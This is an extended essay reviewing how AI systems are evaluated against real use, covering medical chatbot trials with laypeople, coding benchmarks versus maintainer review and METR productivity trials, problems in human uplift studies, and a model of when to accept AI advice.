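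Two participants given the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Emergency care was right, because the scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme example of inconsistency, but the messages differed in one detail. Science News reports in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the participant who got the right advice had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever". The other didn't mention that it came on suddenly. Sudden onset is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o had some reason to answer differently, but it should have asked how the headache had started, as a doctor would have done.

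Participants also often left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions that participants then named, 38.7% were on the lists, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back information to check the model's suggestions against later. Some of the models' answers also gave people reason to ignore them. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the participants all lived in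 the UK. But some people handled such errors well. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), the participant steered the conversation back to the right answer.

### The choice of care

Going to the right place matters more to most patients than knowing the name of their illness, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the right place. Across all groups, participants chose the option the doctors had agreed on 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

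The models' own knowledge also limited results on this question. Given the full scenario, they chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases on average, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. Even a participant who described everything perfectly and followed the advice exactly would, on average, have chosen the wrong level of care more than four times in ten.

The score counts all wrong choices equally. If the doctors recommended an ambulance, going to the emergency department is scored the same as staying at home, although staying at home is much more likely to be fatal. Bean and colleagues therefore reported overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately, and anyone testing a chatbot for the public should do the same.

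Users' opinions did not reflect these results. After the trial, the GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though it had been no better at choosing care and had named fewer relevant conditions.

A model's results when tested alone also depend on how the tester puts the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines a report that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, recommended too low a level of care in 51.6% of emergencies. In that test, the model had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The 2026 paper tested six leading models on 60 of the original cases in four formats, including free text written as a patient might write it, and attributes part of the failure to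 the format. The ban on questions seems especially unhelpful, because a question would have helped the participant who left out that the headache was sudden.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their participants' results. One used the 236 questions in MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. They compared each model's score on a scenario's questions with how participants using that model had done on the same scenario. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to participants' success. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

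The exam scores for single scenarios were imprecise. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, so one more right answer would have raised that score by 17 points, and such noise weakens any correlation. The comparison also addresses a narrower question than the 1995 study group did. It shows that exam scores are a poor guide to which illnesses people will struggle with when they use a chatbot. To learn whether models with higher exam scores serve the public better, researchers would need to test many models with users. This trial tested only three, and their users did about equally well.

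The researchers also tested the models with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. The simulated patient then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. In 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both figures were well above those for real participants.

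A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if simulated patients did worse on the same scenarios as real users. Their scores were only weakly related for choosing care. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about two or three points higher. The scores were unrelated for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even their upper limits fall well short of a one-to-one match.

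The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. They averaged 57.3%, almost the same as the 56.3% the models scored with no patient, so on this question the simulation may have done little more than retest the models alone. A language model playing a patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and doesn't get bored or skim the reply. A simulator trained on real people's conversations might do better than one that only follows a prompt.

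Developers still rely heavily on simulated patients. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides people through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It navigated them correctly 99.1% of the time in a test on 37,200 simulated examples. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes a broader evaluation for emergency triage tools, which covers the conversation, the advice to the patient and the summary for the clinician as well as the urgency rating. Its patients are also simulated, using a language model.

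*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that exam-style cases skip the step of turning a vague complaint into a clear description. In a clinic, the doctor does this by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66. It also describes four test cases that open with incomplete, misspelled messages about a problem that sounds harmless and only later proves dangerous.

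Doctors wrote those messages, but developers could use real ones, because Bean and colleagues have published their data. A developer could send the participants' opening messages to a new model and count how often it asks for the missing fact, such as how suddenly the headache began. This would test the first step with words that people typed, though it would not show whether people follow the advice.

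### A diagnostic system without a patient

Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that imitate a panel of doctors. They ask questions about a simulated case, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in Science, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist doctors with reference materials got 36% of them right. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the doctors 47%.

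This is a much better test of a diagnostician than an exam, because the system has to work out what to ask rather than rely on a user to volunteer the important symptoms. But the answers come from a written case, so nobody forgets to mention something or misunderstands a question. The diagnosis then goes straight to a scorer, while Bean's participants had to understand and use what the model told them. The test therefore leaves out both exchanges with the user that went wrong in Bean's trial.

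The results are more relevant to a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis, but the doctors in the comparison were generalists, who would normally refer cases this hard to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is to follow.

That study will have to measure what doctors do with the system's suggestions, because even experts don't always use good advice well. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that compared clinicians alone, the AI alone and both together,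 the combination did not always beat the AI alone.

### Newer models and real symptoms

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. They concede that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that this alone would help users. Their doubt seems justified for naming conditions. The 2024 models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add at most about five points. Any larger improvement would have to come from asking users better questions and explaining suggestions more clearly. Better knowledge could help more with the choice of care, which the 2024 models got right little more than half the time.

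The participants also only imagined being ill, so they didn't have the fear that might make a real patient read a reply more carefully, or panic and misread it. Working from a written scenario could have hurt them, because a person with a real headache knows how it started and can answer further questions about it, while a participant knew only what the scenario contained. It could also have helped them, because the scenario stated all the important symptoms clearly.

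In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their real symptoms to a chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. The chatbot was built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model than those in Bean's trial. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One responded to what the user wrote, much like an ordinary chatbot. The other four led the conversation, two with the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history and two with questions they generated themselves.

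The team checked the chatbot's accuracy using 517 of the participants who reported a health professional's diagnosis. Clinicians judged whether that diagnosis appeared in the chatbot's list of five possibilities. The versions that led the conversation were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

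The chatbot also did better than clinicians who worked from the same transcripts, though these clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own. The diagnoses used as the answer key came from the participants' memory, and some participants had received theirs before they talked to the chatbot, which may have helped them describe what was wrong.

These results are much more favourable than Bean's, but Breda and colleagues measured what the chatbot concluded, not what people understood or did afterwards. Their study is good evidence that a chatbot can make up for incomplete descriptions by asking questions. It doesn't address the larger loss in Bean's trial, which came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

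*Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier German trial that tested that later step alone. Each of the 600 participants read one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, then chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating themselves. They then read either ChatGPT's reply to the full case or the result from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

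| | Right choice before advice | Right choice after advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

ChatGPT's advice didn't help in this trial, even though nobody could leave out a symptom. The gain with Ada shows that the public can benefit from a computer's advice. Ada may have helped more because its advice was more accurate or easier to act on. Kopka and colleagues picked Ada because it was among the best symptom checkers in earlier studies, so the result is weak evidence about symptom checkers in general.

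A much larger Chinese trial of newer chatbots with the public ended in July 2025, but its registry entry, as listed by Syfrah (2025), does not yet give any results. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases, guessed up to three diagnoses and chose a level of care. They then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Unlike Bean's design, this shows whether each person's answers improved. The organisers also gave the cases to 33 experienced doctors and to four AI models working alone.

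The organisers registered the trial in November 2025, more than four months after it had finished, so the registration is not evidence that they chose the outcome measures before seeing the data. They also excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes in the search group, or under six minutes in the chatbot group. Chatting may take longer than searching, which could justify the difference, but the higher cutoff could also remove more hurried people from the chatbot group. The careful people who remain would probably do better with any tool.

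### A chatbot that reports to the doctor

A chatbot can also help patients without asking them to choose a diagnosis or a level of care. Tao, Zhou and Ding tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, suggests preliminary diagnoses and tests, and writes a referral report for the specialist to read.

The randomised trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two health centres. Some patients used PreA alone, some used it with help from staff, and some went to the specialist without using it.

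| | Without PreA | PreA alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Doctors' rating of care coordination | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication | 3.44 | 3.99 |

Patients who used PreA on their own did as well on these measures as those who had help. This is encouraging for clinics with few staff. In Bean's trial, by contrast, people struggled to use a chatbot unaided. But PreA's patients had an easier task, because they answered questions about themselves and a doctor made the decisions.

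Local staff and other stakeholders helped design PreA. Tao and colleagues compared it with a version of the same model further trained on local dialogues, and PreA did better on clinical decisions. The comparison supports the 1995 study group's advice to find out what users need, since training on local dialogues worked less well than consulting the people involved.

The trial's main outcomes were time and opinions. The specialists almost certainly knew which patients came with a report, which may have influenced their ratings, and a group without reports was likely to score low on coordination. Saving 76 seconds per patient is valuable to a crowded clinic if the specialists reach the same diagnoses as before, but dangerous if they miss things they would have found by asking. To find out, a health service would need to follow the patients for some months and compare how often the doctors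 in each group had to change their diagnosis.

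## Coding assistants: test scores and experienced developers

A tester can run a program to see whether it works, so code is easier to score than a lesson or medical advice. The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem is an issue, such as a bug report, that a developer has already fixed. The tester gives a model the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and the model writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The change counts as correct if it passes the tests for the fix without breaking what worked before.

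Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also need the code to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project, because they or their successors will have to change it later.

### What maintainers accept

METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. They didn't know who had written each change.

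The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or changed standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

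Test scores and maintainers' judgments also improved at different times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues and its successor, Claude Opus 4, passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed but fell short on quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on only 63, but its code was better. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed on 61 and wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models. A buyer who looked only at the scores would have seen almost no difference between Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

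METR didn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises after a reviewer comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. But METR also helped the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, but a gap between scores and usable work remains in at least one workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

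### Faults in the tests

The hidden tests can also give wrong results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found that 200 of its 731 public tasks were broken, while experienced software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

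Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. Both problems come from reusing tests that developers wrote to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model isn't given.

The best score on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can get at most 70% from the sound ones, so at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks.

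### Benchmark scores and programmers' output

*RealHumanEval* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the validation that the 1995 study group wanted. More than 200 programmers solved coding problems with help from one of several language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Programmers were more productive with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains were not proportional to the differences in score. Benchmark scores were therefore useful for ranking the models, but a poor guide to how much more a better model would help programmers.

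The researchers found preferences less useful, because signs that programmers liked a model's help, such as how often they accepted its suggestions, did not track how well the programmers performed. A company that chose an assistant by its acceptance rate could pick one that its staff liked but that did not help them.

The problems in that study were short and self-contained. Most professional programmers work on large bodies of existing code, and often know them well.

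### Sixteen developers in their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

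Each developer listed real tasks of about two hours that needed doing, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks in the study, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They logged their time, including time spent on reviewers' comments, and most recorded their screens.

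| | Change in time per task with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Result of the trial | +19% |

The interval around the result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so AI probably slowed these developers down, though perhaps only slightly. A task that would have taken them 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. They estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, which implies they thought such a task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

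The 19% also rests on times that the developers reported themselves. They could apparently log the hours they had worked on a task, but couldn't judge how long the same task would have taken without AI. Nobody observes that time, so a trial estimates it from the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The pupils in Turkey who didn't notice that a chatbot had lowered their exam marks had the same difficulty judging how they would have done without it.

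METR's later maintainer review makes the slowdown a little less surprising. The best models of early 2025 could pass the tests on 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues, but a developer working to a strict standard must also find and fix the faults the tests miss.

### Who gains from the tool

Becker and colleagues examined 20 factors that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They stressed that many of these factors were specific to the setting. Someone who has worked on a project for five years already knows where to make a change and which conventions to follow, so an assistant can save them little searching. They may also know things about the code that nobody has written down for the assistant to read. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though METR gave them basic training.

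Earlier trials with other users had found gains. In one by Peng and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues cite, participants were 56% faster with AI at writing a very basic web server in JavaScript. The task was much like a benchmark problem. It was self-contained and came with tests to pass, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a larger gap in the same experiments, with gains concentrated among junior developers and little or none for senior developers who knew their code.

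The 26% isn't directly comparable with METR's 19%. If working hours stayed the same, completing 26% more tasks would mean about 21% less time on each. But developers with AI may divide their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without more work getting done. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

Still, the difference in users is probably part of the explanation. In the 1995 study group's grid, a new recruit and a five-year veteran would belong in different rows even if they worked on the same project with the same assistant.

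### A follow-up with a shrinking control group

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
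| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero change. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its figures very weak evidence of how much faster.

The main problem was that people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because doing them by hand would take 20 hours.

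Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds those five tasks from a trial, the trial will find no saving, however well it is run.

Developers also left some submitted tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer completed none of these. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent takes an hour and its user spends 50 minutes of that on another job, the time spent on the task could be counted as ten minutes or 60.

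TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. The time saving was 6% across all the developers, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then made the deliberately generous assumption that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying several and reported no margins of error. The difference between 12% and 5% suggests that developers may have some idea of where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much.

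### Asking people how much they gain

Surveys, which need no control group, report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI let them work three times as fast. Median answers to how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

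METR distinguished speed from value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, a large gain in speed on something that adds little to the project.

Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when METR's trial found that it slowed experienced developers down. The groups were different, so both findings could be right, but METR had other reasons to doubt the estimates. It examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and was confident that the claims were too high in the two cases where it could inspect public results of the work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR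 emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

Surveys of this kind still inform judgments about safety. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, objected that the company's staff survey on the use of its model provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

### Counting what companies produce

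*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. It estimated that engineers who adopted AI agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes that go through review) than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted throughout the four-month study, so novelty probably doesn't explain it. These engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% is the benefit of adding agents to those tools. The study did not assign agents at random, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the value they deliver.

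Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After a company adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished pieces of work that reached users did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing had become the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

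Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that the gains from AI tools shrank at later stages, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More apps appeared in app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

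In the 1995 study group's terms, lines of code are user-transparent and a release is user-visible. The gain from an assistant shrinks as the measure moves from lines of code toward releases, so the reported gain depends heavily on which measure the evaluator chooses. A company whose reviewers are already overloaded may gain little from an assistant that writes code faster, and more from one whose changes need fewer corrections. A benchmark that only runs tests can't distinguish between these two assistants.

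### Threats to user trials

The METR trials used real tasks and expert users, as the 1995 study group had asked, but they still became hard to interpret within a year. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in other fields. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had run human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance at a task. The studies covered subjects including biological risk, cybersecurity, medicine and software. The table lists six of the nine problems the paper identifies, with some of the remedies the interviewees proposed.

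| Problem | How it arises | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear control group | People without the new AI still have other tools, some of which contain AI | State which tools the AI is replacing, and agree on standard control conditions |
| Differences in skill with AI | A novice may gain nothing today and a great deal after six months of practice | Test or train people first, and balance the groups by experience |
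| The AI changes during the study | One team noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests | Get developers to keep a fixed version available |
| Contamination | People in the control group use AI anyway, or pick up ideas from those who have it | Use restricted laptops, separate the groups, and let people admit to cheating without penalty |
| Expectations | People know whether they have AI and may behave accordingly | Hide the condition from those who grade the work |
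| Secrecy | Companies withhold details for commercial or security reasons | Give fuller reports to a restricted group of readers |

METR dealt with some of these problems. Screen recordings in its first trial let the researchers check that developers were following the rules, and the maintainers in its later study didn't know which changes came from a model. Secrecy is harder for outside researchers to deal with. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and readers can't check much of the reasoning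 behind it.

Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Short laboratory tasks keep the control group away from AI, but they are less like real work. Long workplace trials are more realistic, but they give people more time to cheat, share tips or receive a new version of the model.

All of these studies become dated as models and tools change. Testers can run a benchmark on a new model the day it is released, but a user trial needs new participants each time. METR published its first result within weeks of collecting the last data, which is very quick for research with people, but the developers who returned in August were already using different tools. Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, before most of the problems in METR's second trial were known. Their interviewees warned that a study measures the effect of one model on one group at one time, while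 readers often want to know what will happen over the next few years.

### Trials without an AI-free group

METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

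Nobody had to give up AI, and everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the work they most wanted help with. However, the pilot didn't compare either model with no AI. Its task also has a clear numerical goal, which makes it more like a benchmark problem than like most work in a large project.

Losing the AI-free group matters much less to someone choosing between assistants than it did to METR, which wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research. A company can randomly assign each task to one of two assistants, and few developers would object. If it is introducing a tool in stages anyway, it can randomly choose which teams go first. One of Paskov's interviewees thought researchers had neglected this inexpensive kind of experiment.

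A company comparing two coding assistants should count reviewers' hours as well as authors', and measure output by features that reach users instead of lines of code. Even then, it would probably miss a 10% difference between the two if it had fewer people than the 47 new developers in METR's study, because METR's estimate for that group had an interval 24 points wide. The company could learn something sooner by having its maintainers review a sample of test-passing changes from each assistant, without knowing which assistant wrote them, and record how long each change takes to fix.

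## AI advisers: predicting the result of a person and a model together

Trials like METR's take months, and their results soon go out of date. Evaluators would save a lot of time if they could predict how well a person will do with a model from data that are quicker to collect, such as how often each is right alone. In the simplest case to analyse, the model acts as an adviser. It recommends an answer, and the person either accepts it or ignores it and works out the answer alone.

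Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best adviser, just as the best-ranked tennis player may not be the best doubles partner.

### When to accept advice

In the analysis, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −b. Working out the answer subtracts c for the person's time and effort, while accepting advice subtracts nothing. A person working alone is right with probability a.

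| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the advice | 1 | −b |
| Work alone | 1 − c | −b − c |

Suppose the model's answer is right with probability h. On average, accepting it is worth h − (1 − h)b, which equals (1 + b)h − b. Working alone is worth (1 + b)a − b − c. The person should accept if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Adding b to both sides and dividing by 1 + b gives the rule:

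accept if h ≥ a − c/(1 + b)

If working alone took no effort, a person should take advice only from a model at least as reliable as they are. Effort lowers this threshold, because a slightly worse answer may be worth accepting to save the work. More serious mistakes raise it again. For a person who is right 90% of the time and loses 0.1 in effort by working alone, the threshold is 0.85 if the loss from a mistake is 1, and 0.89 if it is 9.

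### A less accurate model that helps more

That person, with a = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 0.1, could get advice from either of two invented models. Model A is certain about half of the cases and always right on those. It is right 50% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Model B is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. Both models report their confidence correctly.

With model A, the person accepts the advice on the half of cases where the model is certain and earns 1 per case. On the other half they work alone and earn 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.70, so the average is 0.85. Model B's confidence never reaches the threshold of 0.85, so the person works alone on every case and earns 0.70, the same as without a model.

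The result reverses for a novice who is right only 60% of the time. The novice's threshold is 0.55, and working alone earns 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.10. Accepting everything from model B makes sense for them.

| | Model A | Model B | No model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy alone | 75% | 80% | |
| Skilled person earns (a = 0.9) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Novice earns (a = 0.6) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

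This is a small version of the grid that the 1995 study group wanted. Someone could fill it in without a user study if they knew how accurate the users are, how much they lose through effort and mistakes, and how the model's accuracy varies from case to case. A benchmark usually reports only the model's average accuracy.

Model A's advantage can disappear as models improve. If model B were right 95% of the time on every case, the skilled person would accept all its answers and earn 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, more than with model A. Model B would overtake model A at 92.5% accuracy. Once a model clears the threshold on every case, the person accepts all its answers and the team's earnings depend only on the model's accuracy, so the more accurate of two such models is always the better adviser.

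Improvements below the threshold can fail to help the user at all. If model A went from 50% to 84% on its uncertain half, its accuracy would rise from 75% to 92%, but the skilled person would still earn 0.85. Blasband and Paroubek's claim that users notice only some improvements follows from this arithmetic.

### Training a model to advise

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train better advisers. They trained two simple kinds of model on each of six datasets, two artificial and four real. The real ones covered German loans, American credit risk, criminal reoffending and deaths in hospital. Standard training rewards good probabilities on every case. Their method rewarded the team's expected earnings, so improvements on cases that the person would have handled alone did not count. They assumed a person who is always right, with b = 1 and c = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.75.

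Expected earnings rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, usually with some loss of accuracy. On a dataset designed to illustrate the problem, the simpler model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while what the team would have earned from its actual right and wrong answers rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

That second amount matters more to users, and it fell in 9 of the 12 combinations. Expected earnings rise with a model's confidence in the right answer, so a model can raise them by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. This doesn't help a person who was already accepting those answers. To check whether poor optimisation caused the mismatch, the researchers searched exhaustively through simple models on reduced versions of the data, and the mismatch remained.

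On the credit-risk data, the retrained model was never confident enough for the person to accept its answers, so the person did all the work and earned 0.50. Bansal and colleagues thought this might make sense, because the standard model's expected earnings were only 0.487. But the team would have earned 0.575 from the standard model's actual answers, so retraining seems to have deprived the person of a useful adviser.

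Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on these results, and the example they built shows that accuracy and usefulness can diverge. But the evidence that their training method would help anyone is weak, because no people took part in the experiments and the calculated gains shrank or vanished on most of the data when the penalty for a mistake increased. On the hospital data, expected earnings rose by 0.066 when the penalty was 1 and not at all when it was 5.

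### Confidence that people can't trust

The rule assumes that a model's stated confidence is correct. If model A is just as certain as before but right on only 80% of the cases it is certain about, the skilled person still accepts those answers and earns an average of 0.60 on them instead of 1. Their overall average falls to 0.65, less than they would earn without the model.

Bansal and colleagues also assumed that people act rationally and are equally good at every case. They suggested that when a system's stated confidence is unreliable, people may learn to recognise when it fails, as drivers might learn not to rely on Tesla's Autopilot in sun glare. They warned that following their rule could be dangerous in practice, because the person stops thinking whenever the model is confident.

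Language models rarely attach a probability to an answer. The closest most users get is seeing whether the model answers or admits that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses 3,000 factual questions to measure how well models make this distinction. It comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. The test reports a "hallucination rate", which is easier to understand as a guessing rate. It is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly, rather than declining or giving a partial answer.

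Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking in October 2026 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). According to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), it scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, but its guessing rate rose from 4% to 11%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Carbon and ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for Astra.

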